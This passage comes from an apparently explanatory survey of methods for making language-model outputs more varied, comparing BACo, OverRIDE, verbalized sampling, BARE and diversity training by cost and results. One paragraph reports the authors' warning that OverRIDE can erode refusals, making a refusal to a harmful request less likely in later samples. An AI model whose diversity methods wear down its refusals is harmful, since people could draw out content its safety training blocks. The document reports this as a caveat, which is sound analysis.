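Refinement raised accuracy more than the base model did. Having Llama refine the aligned model's drafts raised accuracy by 7.6 points, and using base-model drafts instead added another 4.4. With 500 questions, a difference of 4 or 5 points between two models could be due to chance, although the base-model drafts did better with both refiners.

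On a coding task, the base model repeated phrases from the examples, and its outputs were more alike than the aligned model's. Prompting an aligned model sometimes gave almost as much variety as using a base model. When GPT-4o wrote several emails in one reply, their average similarity was 0.363, compared with 0.350 for the base model's emails.

### Steering away from earlier answers

OverRIDE gets variety from the aligned model alone by making it less likely to repeat itself. Shi and Pan (2026), in *Diverse Text Decoding via Iterative Reweighting*, train a guide model on the answers generated so far and use it to change the next answer's probabilities:

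p_new ∝ p · (p/q)^s

Here p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the guide's, and s sets the strength. This is DeRa's rule with a mixing weight of 1 + s and the guide in place of the reference model, so OverRIDE moves away from the model's own earlier answers.

Suppose the first answer named Hawaii, and the guide's probability for it rose from 0.90 to 0.95 while the other three tokens kept their relative odds. At s = 0.8, Hawaii's probability in the next answer falls to 0.83. Maine rises from 0.08 to 0.13, but the line break also rises, from 0.005 to 0.008, because the change in the guide's probabilities reflects which tokens the model has already used, not which of the others are good.

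Training a full guide model after each answer would be slow, so Shi and Pan train only a small adapter on the layer that computes the logits. All answers run in parallel, and each token updates the adapter for the next answer. With ten answers per prompt, throughput fell by 8.2% for a 3B model and 6.4% for a 72B model, a much smaller drop than with BACo.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, OverRIDE raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B solved within ten attempts from 81.4% to 86.4% at temperature 0.6, and made the programs more varied. Raising the temperature to 1 without OverRIDE achieved much of the same gain, reaching 85.5% without extra computation. Adding OverRIDE at that temperature raised the figure to 88.5%. On harder mathematics problems, the gains were mostly below one point. Shi and Pan don't report the average accuracy of the later answers, so a user can't tell how much quality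 each one loses.

They also warn that suppressing earlier patterns could damage safety training. If the first answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the guide learns that pattern, and the method makes a refusal less likely in the next answer. BACo doesn't have this problem because its answers don't affect one another.

### Training a model to vary its answers

Developers can instead encourage variety during post-training. Some methods change DPO so that it reduces variety less or gives more weight to good but unusual answers. Others reward a set of answers for differing from one another. This training takes a lot of computation, but the finished model runs at normal speed without a base model.

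Older methods of this kind usually fix the amount of variety during training, but two recent ones try to keep it adjustable. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different kinds of answer in response to different special mode tokens. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to give varied samples on demand, and reports that this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Variety helps at that stage because reinforcement learning has little to compare when a model keeps producing the same solution. Fine-tuning may also help models whose answers vary too much, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues.

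### When two models are the better choice

None of these studies compares BACo directly with verbalized sampling, BARE or OverRIDE, so the choice among them depends mainly on the task and the available models.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACo | Base and aligned models that can continue each other's text | About twice the time and memory | Long, open-ended answers with adjustable variety |
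| Min-p | Token probabilities from one model | Almost none | Limiting errors at high temperatures |
| Verbalized sampling | A prompt | One long reply | Short answers and closed models |
| BARE | A base model, a few examples and any aligned model | Writing each answer twice | Training data |
| OverRIDE | The aligned model's weights | 6–8% of throughput | Several attempts at one problem |
| Diversity training | Weights and a training budget | Training | Heavy, long-term use |

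Asking for many answers in one reply is a sensible first choice for a list of names or travel destinations, because it takes little computation and works with closed models. BACo makes more sense for emails, stories and other long answers that should be independent of one another, and for users who want to change the balance between variety and quality from one request to the next.

Both the base model and the aligned model must be available and fit in memory, and the processor should have room to generate several answers in parallel. The extra cost is easier to justify for occasional use or experiments than for a service with millions of users, where training one model would soon cost less than running two. The aligned model alone is the safer choice for tasks that have a single correct answer or where the model must refuse every time.
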